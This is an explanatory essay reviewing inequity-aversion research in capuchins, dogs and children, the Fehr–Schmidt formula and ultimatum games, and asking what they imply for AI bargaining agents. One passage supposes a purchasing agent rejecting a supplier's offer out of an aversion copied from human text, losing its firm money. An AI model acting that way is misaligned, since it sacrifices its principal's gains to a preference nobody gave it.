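# Inequity aversion in capuchin monkeys and dogs as a test for bargaining AI agents

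## Unequal reward and the games used to study it

In a 2003 experiment, pairs of capuchin monkeys traded tokens with an experimenter for food. When one monkey received cucumber while its partner received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the first monkey sometimes threw the cucumber at the experimenter or stopped trading. The researchers interpreted this as an objection to unequal rewards.

People and firms now let AI systems negotiate, buy and sell for them, and these systems can also end up with the smaller share of a split. An animal's refusal of unequal reward may help predict whether an AI agent will refuse an unequal split, but that depends a good deal on what the animal is refusing and why. Psychologists and economists describe this in different terms.

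Disadvantageous inequity aversion is a negative response to receiving less than another, shown by giving something up or refusing to take part. Advantageous inequity aversion is the same response to receiving more than another. Both depend on social comparison, which means judging one's own reward against what a partner receives. A child who sulks over a small present is making this comparison if the reason is a sibling's bigger one, but not if the present would have disappointed the child even with no sibling there. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) insist on this distinction in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, and their title suggests they doubt that the animals' refusals reflect social comparison.

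Even in children, comparison with a partner explains only some refusals of a smaller share. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, gave children unequal allocations with and without a partner present. The children refused some of the smaller shares when nobody was there to get the larger one, and refused more when a partner was present. Eight- and nine-year-olds refused the larger share only when a partner was present. A count of all refusals therefore overstates how much subjects compare their shares with a partner's, and experimenters need the condition without a partner to measure by how much.

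### Three games about dividing money

Economists study reactions to unequal splits with games in which two people divide a sum. In the dictator game, one player decides on the division and the other has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player, the proposer, offers a split, and the second, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the impunity game, the responder can also reject the offer, but this doesn't punish the proposer, who keeps the share he or she claimed while the responder gets nothing.

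Responders who cared only about money would accept any positive offer in either of the last two games, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing. Proposers who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible, and a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing.

People depart from these predictions, and comparing the games helps explain why. A dictator's offer cannot be rejected, so any gift must have a motive other than fear of rejection. A responder in the impunity game cannot punish the proposer or equalize the payoffs by refusing. *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) uses a private version in which the proposer does not learn of the refusal. The monkey with the cucumber is in a similar position, because refusing it does not take the grape away from its partner.

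### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

The standard way to put a number on the dislike of unequal outcomes comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall against the other) − β × (excess over the other)

U is utility, a score for how much the player likes the outcome. The shortfall is how much less the player gets than the other player, or zero if the player doesn't get less. The excess is how much more the player gets, or zero if the player doesn't get more, so at most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Alpha (α) is the weight on having less, which economists often interpret as envy, and beta (β) is the weight on having more, or guilt. For example, a player with an alpha of 0.5 who gets 3 dollars while the other gets 7 has a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, the same as if each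 player got 1 dollar.

Fehr and Schmidt put limits on the two weights. Beta is at least zero, below 1, and no larger than alpha, on the view that being behind hurts more than being ahead. At a beta of 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At a beta of 1, he would throw the dollar away just to narrow his lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They saw no reason to cap alpha. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so reduces the other player's payoff by at least (1 + alpha)/alpha dollars, which is 3 dollars for an alpha of 0.5 and 1.25 dollars for an alpha of 4.

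Using the formula also requires deciding whom each player compares themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players in a laboratory compare themselves with each other and treat an even split as fair, which is reasonable for strangers who have just drawn their roles at random. They call the choice of reference group an empirical question in all other settings, which surely include experiments on caged monkeys and negotiations involving software.

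The formula yields an acceptance threshold for the ultimatum game, the smallest offer that a responder accepts. Set the whole sum at 1 and let the offer be s, with s below one half. A responder who accepts gets s, the proposer gets 1 − s, and the shortfall is 1 − 2s. The utility of accepting is therefore

s − α(1 − 2s).

Rejecting leaves both players with nothing. There is no money and no gap, so the utility is 0. The responder accepts when accepting is at least as good as that:

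s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0

s(1 + 2α) ≥ α

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With an alpha of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the sum. With an alpha of 1, it is 1/3, or about 33%. It stays below one half however large alpha gets, because an even split leaves the responder no shortfall. Beta does not affect the responder's decision. A responder offered more than half could remove the gap only by giving up his or her own larger share, which is not worthwhile for any beta below 1.

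Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of alphas to match the ultimatum experiments available at the time. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) restate this mix in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*. The thresholds follow from the formula.

| Alpha | Smallest offer accepted | Assumed share of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | anything | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% |

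Suppose a selfish proposer faces responders from this mix. Six in ten accept an offer of a quarter, which earns the proposer 45% of the sum on average. Nine in ten accept a third, which earns the proposer 60%, the most this proposer can expect. A fairly generous offer is therefore poor evidence that a proposer is fair-minded, since a selfish one who guesses well about the responder would make it too. Rejections are more informative, because in a single anonymous game the responder gains nothing by rejecting.

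### How people play

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. These two figures are the usual human benchmarks, and researchers now compare AI systems with them.

Average offers vary widely between studies. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite one study in the Peruvian Amazon with a mean offer of 26% of the sum and another in Japan with 51%. Responders rejected offers less often when the sum was larger, and more often when they had to state the minimum they would accept before seeing an offer.

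The 16% rejection rate depends on which offers proposers made, so two populations could share it and still have quite different thresholds for rejecting an offer, if one received lower offers than the other. Most of the offers were close to even. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulated, 71% of offers lay between 40% and 50% of the sum and under 4% fell below a fifth. To measure how people respond to low offers, an experiment has to ensure that they receive some. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) allowed proposers only two choices, an even split or 80:20 in their own favour. Responders rejected the 80:20 offer 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game and 6.5% of the time in the impunity game.

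Nunnari and Pozzi gathered estimates from 40 articles and found a mean of 0.467 for alpha and 0.331 for beta. With that alpha, the threshold formula gives a smallest acceptable offer of about 24%. I would be cautious about relying on the average, though, because around 40% of the individual estimates of alpha were zero or negative, and games against another player gave higher estimates than choices a person makes alone.

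A single experiment can differ widely from that average, as Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's did. Their responders were dividing ten cents and named the least they would accept in advance, and 49% asked for an even split. In whole cents, that means refusing four out of ten, which requires an alpha above 2. In Fehr and Schmidt's mix, only one person in ten has an alpha that high. The tiny stakes and the advance commitment both make refusal more likely, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that these people were unusually envious. But it does mean that an alpha from one task is an unreliable guide to behaviour in another, even within one species.

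The formula predicts dictators' behavior less well. A dictator who gives away a share x of a sum of 1 has a utility of (1 − x) − β(1 − 2x). This rises with x if β is above one half and falls if β is below it, so the formula predicts that the dictator will give either half or nothing. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. Many real gifts fall between the two predicted values. Fehr and Schmidt knew of the problem and suggested that some people's dislike of being ahead does not grow linearly.

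Children also give up rewards to avoid getting the smaller share. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The experimenter set out either one treat for each child or one for one child and four for the other. One child decided for both. If that child accepted, each got the treats on their own side, and if that child refused, neither got any. In all seven societies, children gave up their own treat to stop a peer from getting four. They did so by the age of four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by ten in the Mexican village. Children refused the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and this behavior emerged later in childhood.

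As in the ultimatum game, a rejection here means neither child gets treats, but the peer did not propose the split and so has done nothing to deserve punishment. The result is therefore decent evidence that the children disliked getting less than a peer. It is less clear that they were acting out of fairness, and Blake and colleagues allow that they may simply have been guarding their standing against a rival.

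### Language models as players

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and developers adjust it to improve its predictions. Such collections tend to include economics papers and textbooks, so a model may have learned the rules of the ultimatum game, and its usual results, before anyone asks it to play. Then, in post-training, developers shape how the model answers and acts by showing it examples of good responses, rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, and rewarding success on tasks that a computer can check.

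A language-model agent is a language model that takes actions, such as making offers, accepting them or buying things, often on someone else's behalf. Software describes the situation to the model in text, the model replies with an action, and the software carries it out and reports what happened. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had twelve models play the ultimatum game this way, with each model playing both roles and dividing 100 points, and compared the results with the human figures of 40% and 16%.

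Oosterbeek and colleagues left out every study in which no real money was at stake, so the human benchmarks describe people who gave up cash when they rejected an offer. A model that turns down 20 points gives up nothing it could spend, which makes the comparison less direct than it looks.

Outside the laboratory, a refusal usually loses money for the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts and who receives its gains. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent is bargaining over a saving of 100 dollars and the supplier offers to pass on 20. If the agent refuses and the deal falls through, the firm is 20 dollars worse off than if the agent had accepted. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber, by contrast, bears the loss itself. The "own payoff" in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is therefore ambiguous for an agent, and so is any alpha estimated from its refusals. An agent that holds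 out for 25% may be following the firm's instructions, or it may be repeating a pattern from human text, in which case the firm loses money because of an aversion it didn't ask for.

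## Capuchins exchanging tokens for unequal food

The results of the cucumber-and-grape experiment come from only five female brown capuchins. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, who studied primates at Emory University in Atlanta, published it as *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). Brosnan got the idea from economists' experiments on how people react to inequity, according to Science News' *Unfair Trade*. The paper starts from Fehr and Schmidt's theory. Researchers have since looked for the effect in other capuchins and found it in about half of their attempts.

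### The 2003 experiment

Brosnan and de Waal began with five female and five male capuchins, all of which had traded tokens with people for at least two years. In a preliminary round, only the females were less willing to trade for cucumber when a partner got a grape, and only they went on to the full experiment. The rates below therefore come from monkeys that had already shown the effect once.

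Two monkeys sat in adjoining compartments separated by mesh, where they could watch each other trade. The experimenter gave a monkey a small granite rock and held out an open palm, and the monkey had 60 seconds to put the rock in it. If it did, the experimenter took a piece of food from a transparent bowl visible to both monkeys and handed it over. The monkey did not learn which food it would get until it had returned the rock. The partner went first, and the two alternated until each had taken 25 turns. Each female went through every condition twice, on different days.

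The poor reward was a quarter of a cucumber slice and the good one was a grape. Given a choice, every monkey took the grape at least 90% of the time. They also readily traded tokens for cucumber when no better food was available, so a later refusal could not simply mean that they disliked it.

In the equal condition, both monkeys traded for cucumber. In the unequal condition, the partner traded for a grape and the subject for cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal added two controls. In one, the experimenter handed the partner a grape without asking for a token, and the subject then had to trade for cucumber. In the other, the subject traded for cucumber without a partner while the experimenter piled up grapes where the partner usually sat. Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, gives the share of exchanges that the monkeys completed, and subtracting it from 100% gives the failure rate.

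| Condition | Completed | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trade for cucumber | 95% | 5% |
| Partner trades for a grape | 60% | 40% |
| Partner gets a grape without trading | 20% | 80% |
| Grape in the partner's empty place | 55% | 45% |

Other accounts differ by a few percentage points. *Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) cites failure rates of 43% for the unequal condition and 49% for the empty-place condition.

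A failed exchange could mean that the monkey kept or threw away the token, or that it traded the token and then refused the food. Over all four conditions, token failures made up 45.4% of failures and food refusals 54.6%. In the unequal condition, the monkeys refused the cucumber on 25% of trials, according to Brosnan and de Waal (2006), in *Partial Support From a Nonreplication*, which leaves 15 to 20% of trials for token failures. Refusing the cucumber is the closest to rejecting an offer in bargaining, because a monkey that keeps its token has not yet seen what it would get for it.

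The monkeys failed to trade at least as often when a grape was placed in the empty spot beside them as when a partner there was eating one, so the totals give no reason to think the partner mattered. Brosnan and de Waal relied instead on changes within a session. Between the first 15 trials and the last 10, failures rose when a partner was getting grapes (the unequal condition) and fell when the grapes were there without a partner. But five monkeys are too few for the test they used, which cannot then give a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the condition made no difference) below 0.06, and gave 0.18 for the unequal condition.

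Brosnan and de Waal reanalyzed the trend in 2004 in *Brosnan and de Waal reply*, a response to critics. They fitted a line to the refusals in each condition, compared the slopes, and got a p-value below 0.001. The degrees of freedom they report, 2 and 69, fit 75 data points, one for each of 25 trials in three conditions. The analysis therefore appears to treat trials as independent, although they all came from the same five monkeys. More trials make the estimate for these five more precise, but they don't show whether other monkeys would behave the same way.

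When the monkeys did complete an exchange, they did so fastest in the unequal condition, a result Brosnan and de Waal called hard to interpret.

### Attempts to repeat it

Schweinfurth and Call's *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity* lists the sample and method of 17 capuchin studies, including the original. The largest is by Megan van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal, who tested 13 monkeys of both sexes in 2007. According to Yong's *Envious capuchin monkeys react badly to raw deals* (2009), the monkeys completed about 90% of exchanges when both partners got the same food and 80% when the partner got a grape for the same work. Refusals again grew more frequent as the trials went on. Completion also fell in the 2003 experiment, but by 35 percentage points rather than 10.

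Van Wolkenten and colleagues also varied the effort required. When a monkey had to trade one rock for cucumber while its partner got cucumber free, it still completed about 90% of exchanges. When it had to trade three rocks, it completed 75%, and fewer still if its partner got free grapes. Takimoto and Fujita (2011), in *I acknowledge your help*, point out that the partner never had to work for its food, so the extra refusals may reflect only how hard the monkey itself had to work. The 90% completion rate also complicates the 80% failure rate of 2003, since an idle partner made no difference here when both monkeys got cucumber and the subject had only one rock to return.

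When both monkeys got grapes, they did whatever work the experimenters asked. They did not react to getting more than their partner. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, capuchins may have an alpha (an aversion to getting less than others), but these experiments found no sign of a beta (an aversion to getting more).

In 2006, Roma, Silberberg and colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate the 2003 results, using eight females and no tokens. In each pair, one monkey took a grape from the experimenter's hand while the other watched, and the experimenter then offered the watcher cucumber. Watchers seldom refused it, and they refused about as often when the other monkey was also getting cucumber. Monkeys that had been getting grapes refused more often when they were switched to cucumber. Roma and colleagues called this a frustration effect and suggested that it also explained the 2003 results,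 because the monkeys in that study had alternated between the two roles.

Brosnan and de Waal objected that food handed out for free is not a reward for anything, and that Roma's group had compared their own rate of food refusal, about 15%, with the 2003 rate for food and token failures combined, when the proper comparison was 25%. Both points are fair, though the second doesn't explain why the partner's food made no difference to the monkeys watching. Brosnan and de Waal also found in their own data that three of the five females had faced the unequal condition before ever getting a grape in the experiment, and that these three refused about as often as the two that had already had grapes. That counts against frustration as Roma and colleagues defined it, but Brosnan and de Waal themselves said that statistics would be meaningless with so few monkeys.

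In 2006, Dubreuil, Gentile and Visalberghi also gave food to six capuchins in Rome without requiring anything in exchange, and found no inequity aversion. The monkeys refused less food when a partner was present. Fletcher attributes this to social facilitation, the tendency of animals to eat more when others are eating.

The complaint about free food does not apply to the next two studies, which also failed to find inequity aversion. Silberberg, Crescimbene and colleagues (2009), in *Does inequity aversion depend on a frustration effect?*, had 11 females trade tokens in pairs, and Schweinfurth and Call class the result as negative. Fontenot, Watson and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Food Preferences on Token Exchange and Behavioural Responses to Inequality*, tested five females and varied both the food and the work. The presence of a partner did not affect whether the monkeys accepted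 or ate the poorer food.

In a 2018 study, Talbot, Brosnan and colleagues tested two groups of capuchins, one of six monkeys and one of seven. The monkeys responded when a partner got better food but not when the partner got more of the same food. Schweinfurth and Call found no token study in which unequal amounts had an effect. This limits how far even the positive token results apply to bargaining, because the two shares in an ultimatum game differ only in amount. Researchers also can't calculate an alpha from cucumber and grapes, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula requires both payoffs in the same unit and the preference test shows only which food the monkeys like better.

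### Letting the monkey choose

A monkey in the token exchange task can only accept or refuse the food the experimenter offers. In a pulling task, the monkey pulls a bar or drawer that delivers food to itself and a partner, so its choices show which distribution it prefers.

Fletcher ran the clearest of these experiments. Seven male capuchins each chose one of two containers to open. Both containers gave the chooser one piece of food, but one also gave a partner one piece, while the other gave the partner three. Each monkey made 12 choices with each of seven partners, and the same number with no partner present. With a partner present, the monkeys chose the equal container more often than chance. When alone, they showed no preference, even though the three pieces were just as visible. Because every piece was the same kind of food, Fletcher could also rule out disappointment at missing a better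 kind.

The result is weaker than it first sounds, because only one of the seven monkeys showed a significant difference on its own. Six shifted in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce that about 6% of the time. The monkeys also gave up nothing by choosing the equal container, so their choices do not meet the strict definition of disadvantageous inequity aversion. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the equal container is worth 1 to the operator and the unequal one 1 − 2α, so a monkey with any α above zero should always pick the equal container. Most of these monkeys were far from doing that.

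Other pulling tasks measured something closer to generosity. Takimoto and Fujita let four operators choose whether the partner got a peanut or a few leaves of parsley, while the operators themselves always received a peanut. When the partner had first pulled a handle to bring the food within reach, the operators gave it the peanut in 65 to 70% of trials, more often than when nobody sat opposite. When the operator did all the work, the partner's presence made no difference, although Takimoto and Fujita had expected inequity-averse operators to give an idle partner the peanut less often than they delivered it to an empty cage.

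In an earlier experiment by Takimoto, Kuroshima and Fujita (2010), capuchins facing a subordinate preferred to let the subordinate have the better food when no equal option was available. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they disliked getting less.

*Partner's Behavior, Not Reward Distribution, Determines Success in an Unequal Cooperative Task* (Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal, 2006) reports an experiment in which two monkeys had to pull together to bring in a heavy tray. The tray held either the same food on both sides or a grape on one side and apple on the other, and the monkeys could choose sides or walk away. Unequal food did not make them less successful. Pairs that shared the grapes fairly evenly were more than twice as successful as pairs in which one monkey took most of them, which Brosnan and colleagues saw as a benefit of equitable behaviour. However, only two of the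 eight unrelated pairs shared this way, and these two also did much better when both sides held apple, so they may just have got on well.

*Competing demands of prosociality and equity in monkeys* (Brosnan, Houser and colleagues, 2010) used the pulling task most like the ultimatum game. Ten females could each pull in a tray holding food for themselves and a partner. If a monkey didn't pull, neither got anything, so she could prevent an unequal outcome by giving up her own cucumber. But the monkeys pulled about as often when the tray held cucumber for them and a grape for the partner as when it held cucumber for both. The partner's grape had an effect only when the monkey pulling would get nothing. In that case, the monkeys pulled more readily to give the partner cucumber than to give it a grape (one-tailed p = 0.043).

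Brosnan and colleagues concluded that capuchins will accept a limited disadvantage to help a partner. The evidence for helping is weak, because none of their four comparisons between partner present and partner absent met the significance threshold of 0.013, which they had set to allow for multiple tests. The absence of refusals is harder to dismiss, because the same research group had reported refusals in the token exchange task.

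In *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015) gave eight capuchins a task designed to match experiments with human adults and children, in which subjects must give up a reward to avoid inequality. The monkeys decided based on the food they themselves were offered, and neither their choices nor their reaction times depended on whether a partner was there to benefit. Blake and colleagues found that children in seven societies refuse unequal offers in comparable tasks.

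### Seventeen studies together

Schweinfurth and Call sorted the results by task. They count datasets, because some papers contain more than one experiment.

| Task | Found inequity aversion | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | 5 | 5 |
| Bar or drawer pulling | 4 | 1 |
| Free food | 0 | 5 |

Their text gives five negative datasets for token exchange, while their own summary table shows four. The median study had eight monkeys.

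The row for pulling, which looks like the best evidence, needs careful reading because only one of its four positive datasets, Fletcher's, shows capuchins avoiding the smaller share. The other three are the two from Takimoto's group and the joint pulling task in which unequal food did not reduce success. The list also leaves out the 2010 experiment in which ten females kept pulling for cucumber while the partner got a grape.

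Schweinfurth and Call conclude that effort matters, and that capuchins don't mind a partner getting better food when neither monkey has worked for its food. The free-food results are consistent, and de Waal himself co-wrote one of the five negative studies, which tested 12 females. But part of the contrast between trading and free food may come from how researchers count refusals. A monkey that trades can refuse by keeping the token or rejecting the food, while a monkey given free food can only reject it. Effort also can't explain why some research groups find no inequity aversion even when their monkeys trade tokens.

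Results differ sharply by laboratory. Schweinfurth and Call found positive token results at the Yerkes centre and Georgia State University, and uniformly negative results in Rome. Brosnan or de Waal co-wrote the paper behind every positive token dataset, but neither co-wrote a paper behind a negative one. Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys, training and housing may suit the task, or their expectations may have influenced the design or the scoring. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with the null results they also published.

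Schweinfurth and Call looked for causes by asking the researchers how they kept their monkeys. Familiarity, group size and dominance explained nothing, but feeding seemed to matter. Monkeys that had food available before the test, or could count on more soon afterwards, were more likely to show inequity aversion than monkeys on fixed mealtimes. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that inequity aversion may be a trait of monkeys that can do without the food they refuse. This is plausible, since a well-fed animal loses little by throwing away cucumber.

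This pattern could also be due to chance. Information on feeding before the test exists for seven laboratories, four with positive results and three with negative ones. Three of the seven made food available beforehand, and all three had positive results. If feeding had no effect, three laboratories picked at random would all be among the four positive ones 11% of the time. Schweinfurth and Call also examined six other factors, which made it more likely that at least one would show a pattern like this by chance. They say that they cannot establish a cause.

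With samples this small, results can look much the same whether or not an effect is real. Suppose capuchins do object to unequal food, and each monkey has a 75% chance of refusing more often when its partner gets the grape. A researcher with eight monkeys might require at least seven to do so, which would happen by chance only 3.5% of the time if the grape made no difference. Even though the effect is real in this example, only 37% of experiments would meet that requirement.

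If there is no effect, a single comparison would produce a false positive 3.5% of the time, but ten independent comparisons would produce at least one 30% of the time. Capuchin researchers have had many comparisons to choose from. The effect appeared only in females in 2003, only with familiar partners in a 2008 study by de Waal and colleagues, and only for the quality of food in Talbot's study. Each of these may be a real condition on when capuchins object, or a chance result from one of many comparisons.

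Schweinfurth and Call favour the first reading. Excluding datasets in which the food was free, they count nine for inequity aversion and six against, and they think positive results from several laboratories are unlikely to be false positives or the product of bias. But this count gives a dataset from four monkeys the same weight as one from thirteen, a problem that Ritov and colleagues addressed by pooling data from 23 studies of various species. Schweinfurth and Call also propose testing the feeding explanation directly by having laboratories that found no inequity aversion repeat their experiments after several days of plentiful food and compare the results with those under the normal schedule. If the same monkeys began to refuse, researchers would have found a cause of the disagreement between laboratories that they could control.

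## Dogs asked for the paw while a partner is fed

Many pet dogs will give a paw on command, even to a stranger. In 2009, Friederike Range and colleagues at the University of Vienna used this to adapt the capuchin experiment, replacing the token with a paw. The dogs stopped giving the paw when they got nothing while the experimenter fed the dog beside them. They ignored differences in food quality and effort, and they never turned down food. Later experiments, most of them also from Vienna, have made it less certain that the dogs stopped because of the other dog.

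### The 2009 experiment

Range's group tested 29 dogs, each alongside a dog from the same household, according to Scientific American's *Proto-Fairness?*. Two others dropped out because they refused to give the experimenter a paw, and one pair was excluded because a border collie kept trying to herd its partner, according to Scientific American's *Drop Outs and Bloopers*.

The two dogs sat side by side with their owner behind them. The experimenter knelt in front with a bowl of bread, the poorer food, and sausage, the better one. Both foods were visible in every session. The experimenter asked the partner for its paw, then the subject, and alternated for up to 30 requests each. If the subject did not respond, the experimenter repeated the command up to ten times and ended the session if it still did not respond. The main measure was how many times the subject gave its paw before it quit.

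| Session | Subject gets | Partner gets | How often subjects gave the paw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal food | Bread | Bread | Nearly all 30 requests |
| Better food for partner | Bread | Sausage | As often as with equal food |
| No work for partner | Bread | Bread, without giving a paw | As often as with equal food |
| Only partner fed | Nothing | Bread | About two thirds of requests |
| Alone, fed | Bread | No partner | Used to check that dogs would work for a stranger |
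| Alone, unfed | Nothing | No partner | More often than when only the partner was fed |

The rough averages come from Yong (2008), in *Dogs frown on unfair rewards*. Individual dogs varied widely, and Horowitz (2012), in *Fair is Fine, but More is Better*, notes that some unfed dogs quit after giving the paw about five times while others went on to 30. When only the partner was fed, the subjects needed more commands and yawned, scratched and licked their lips more than when both dogs were fed or when they worked alone without a reward.

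A dog that gets nothing for giving its paw will probably stop eventually, with or without a partner beside it. The case for social comparison therefore depends on the last row of the table, where dogs without a partner kept going for longer. Range's group tried to make the two unfed sessions alike. The subject got a piece of sausage before each, so that the drop to no reward was equally large, and neither session came first. When the dog was alone, the experimenter picked up a piece of bread on each trial, moved it towards the partner's empty place and put it back in the bowl, so that the dog would see food moving as it would if a partner were being fed. The main objection later raised against the experiment concerns this gesture.

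In a second experiment, the partner was present throughout. Fourteen new dogs got no reward for giving the paw, once while the partner got bread and once while it also got nothing. When the partner was fed, the dogs needed significantly more commands. They also tended to quit earlier, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

In ultimatum-game terms, these dogs accepted nearly every positive offer and regularly rejected only an offer of nothing, when they had nothing to lose by refusing. Any responder with an alpha above zero would do the same, so the refusals don't show whether the dogs disliked getting less slightly or strongly. It is more informative that dogs kept working for bread beside a partner eating sausage, which suggests that any such dislike was too weak to outweigh a piece of bread. Yong lists other possible reasons they kept working, including that training had taught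 them to carry on for any reward.

### Repeating the paw task

Brucks, Essler and colleagues (2016), in *Inequity Aversion Negatively Affects Tolerance and Contact-Seeking Behaviours towards Partner and Experimenter*, repeated the experiment with 32 other dogs. They omitted the piece of sausage before the session, which critics thought might raise the dogs' hopes, and gave the partner sausage instead of bread when the subject got nothing. The dogs again gave the paw less often in that session than when both were fed or when they worked alone for nothing (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). At least 23 of the 32 gave it at least six fewer times beside a fed partner than alone. The 2016 dogs also quit earlier than the 2009 dogs when only the partner was fed, perhaps because the partner was now getting sausage.

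Brucks and colleagues tested more carefully whether dogs respond to food quality. Range's group had relied on owners to say that their dogs preferred sausage, so Brucks and colleagues required each dog to choose sausage over its poorer food, such as carrots or dry food, in nine of 12 trials. The dogs still worked as long for the poorer food when the partner got sausage as when it didn't (p = 0.46). Brucks and colleagues put the probability of passing the preference test by luck at under 2%, but a dog choosing at random would pass 7% of the time in one session, or about 20% of the time if it used all three sessions it was allowed. A few dogs may therefore have had no real preference, although their owners had picked the poorer food because the dogs didn't particularly like it.

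After each session with a partner, the two dogs could eat sausage from the same bowl. They ate together for less time when the partner had received better food, or the only food, than when both had received the same food. Brucks and colleagues took this as a sign that the subjects had noticed the inequality in food quality but could not act on it while under command.

A simpler possible explanation is that the partner was full. In each of those sessions it had just eaten up to 30 pieces of sausage, so it may have left the bowl early. That would shorten the time the dogs ate together even if the subject didn't mind what had happened. It would also explain why the dogs ate together less the more often an unfed subject had given its paw, since the partner got another piece of sausage on every extra trial. This explanation doesn't fit the results perfectly, because subjects did not spend longer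 eating alone after the session in which they got the poorer food.

In a free period afterwards, subjects took longer to approach the experimenter if only the partner had been fed than if both had. They showed no such delay after working alone without food, so lack of food by itself doesn't seem to have made them slower to approach. Recordings of one or two of these periods were missing for 12 dogs. Heart rate did not differ between any of the sessions.

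McGetrick, Brucks and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion*, found the same paw result both in breeds developed to work closely with people and in breeds developed to work independently.

### Pressing a buzzer

Because asking for a paw by hand is less advisable with wolves, Jennifer Essler, Sarah Marshall-Pescini and Range trained wolves and dogs to press a buzzer on command in a 2017 study. The animals lived in packs at a research centre, and the dogs had grown up in much the same way as the wolves. Two animals from one pack sat in adjoining enclosures, and the experimenter alternated between them as in the paw task.

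Dogs and wolves both pressed the buzzer fewer times when only the partner was fed than when both animals were fed or when they worked alone without a reward. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, conclude that domestication is unlikely to have produced this response. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports that how strongly the animals reacted was related to their rank in the pack. After unequal treatment, the wolves kept away from people, but the dogs did not.

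Some of these animals also responded to food quality, which the pet dogs as a group had not done. McGetrick and Range report that two of nine dogs and three of nine wolves stopped cooperating when their partner got better food. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wolves and Dogs Both Have a Sense of Fairness* makes the effect sound more general than that. All five had pressed the buzzer the full 30 times when the food was equal, and the difference was significant with the two species combined. By quitting, they gave up their own food, much like the capuchins that refused cucumber. Some pet dogs in the 2016 paw study also quit while the partner was getting sausage, but as a group they worked about as long as with equal food. TheScienceBreaker's *Fair or unfair?* suggests that life with people makes pet dogs more tolerant of worse rewards. That is possible, but five animals are weak evidence for it.

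The buzzer gave a different result with pet dogs. In *What Are the Ingredients for an Inequity Paradigm?*, Brucks, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2017) tested 44 dogs in pairs to find out whether dogs object to the person handing out the food or just to the partner having it. For 20 dogs, a visible experimenter gave the command and pushed the food into the enclosure in a bowl. For the other 24, people hidden behind a curtain moved the buzzer and the bowls with sticks.

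In both versions, the dogs pressed less when they got nothing than when both dogs were fed. But they pressed about as often beside a fed partner as they did alone, so the partner's food had no detectable effect on how long they worked. They showed more signs of stress when the partner was there.

Eight of the ten pairs in the visible-experimenter version had already been in the 2016 paw study, so different dogs can't easily explain the change, and something about the task must have mattered. Brucks and colleagues suggested that the dogs had seen no competition over food because each had its own bowls, whereas in the paw task all the food came from one bowl between them. McGetrick, Ausserwöger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion in Dogs* and found that dogs respond to a fed partner even without a shared source, which makes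 the shared bowl a poor explanation for the difference between the two tasks.

McGetrick and Range also suggested in their 2018 review that the lone dogs may have kept giving the paw because they thought the absent partner's food might be for them. The experimenter had carried that food past the dog by hand in the paw task, whereas in the buzzer task it stayed behind a fence, well away from the subject. At the time, they considered this somewhat unlikely to explain the whole result, partly because of the five pack animals that had stopped over food quality.

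### Choosing between two trainers

Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist at Barnard College in New York, had a different objection to the 2009 experiment. The dogs had learned to expect food for giving a paw and then stopped getting it, and animals generally give up behaviour that is no longer rewarded, which psychologists call extinction. A partner that still gets food for the same act might speed up extinction even if the dog has no notion of fairness.

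She therefore designed a task in which the subject always got a treat. Each of the 38 subjects approached two trainers in turn, alongside a second dog provided by the experimenters. Both trainers asked the dogs to sit and gave the subject one treat. The fair trainer also gave the other dog one treat, while the unfair trainer gave it three. After two visits to each trainer, the other dog left and the subject chose which trainer to approach. In another round with new trainers, the unfair trainer gave the other dog nothing.

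Of the 32 dogs that chose in the three-treat round, 25 (78%) went to the trainer who had given the other dog more. In the round where one trainer had given the other dog nothing, 16 dogs chose the fair trainer and 17 chose the unfair one.

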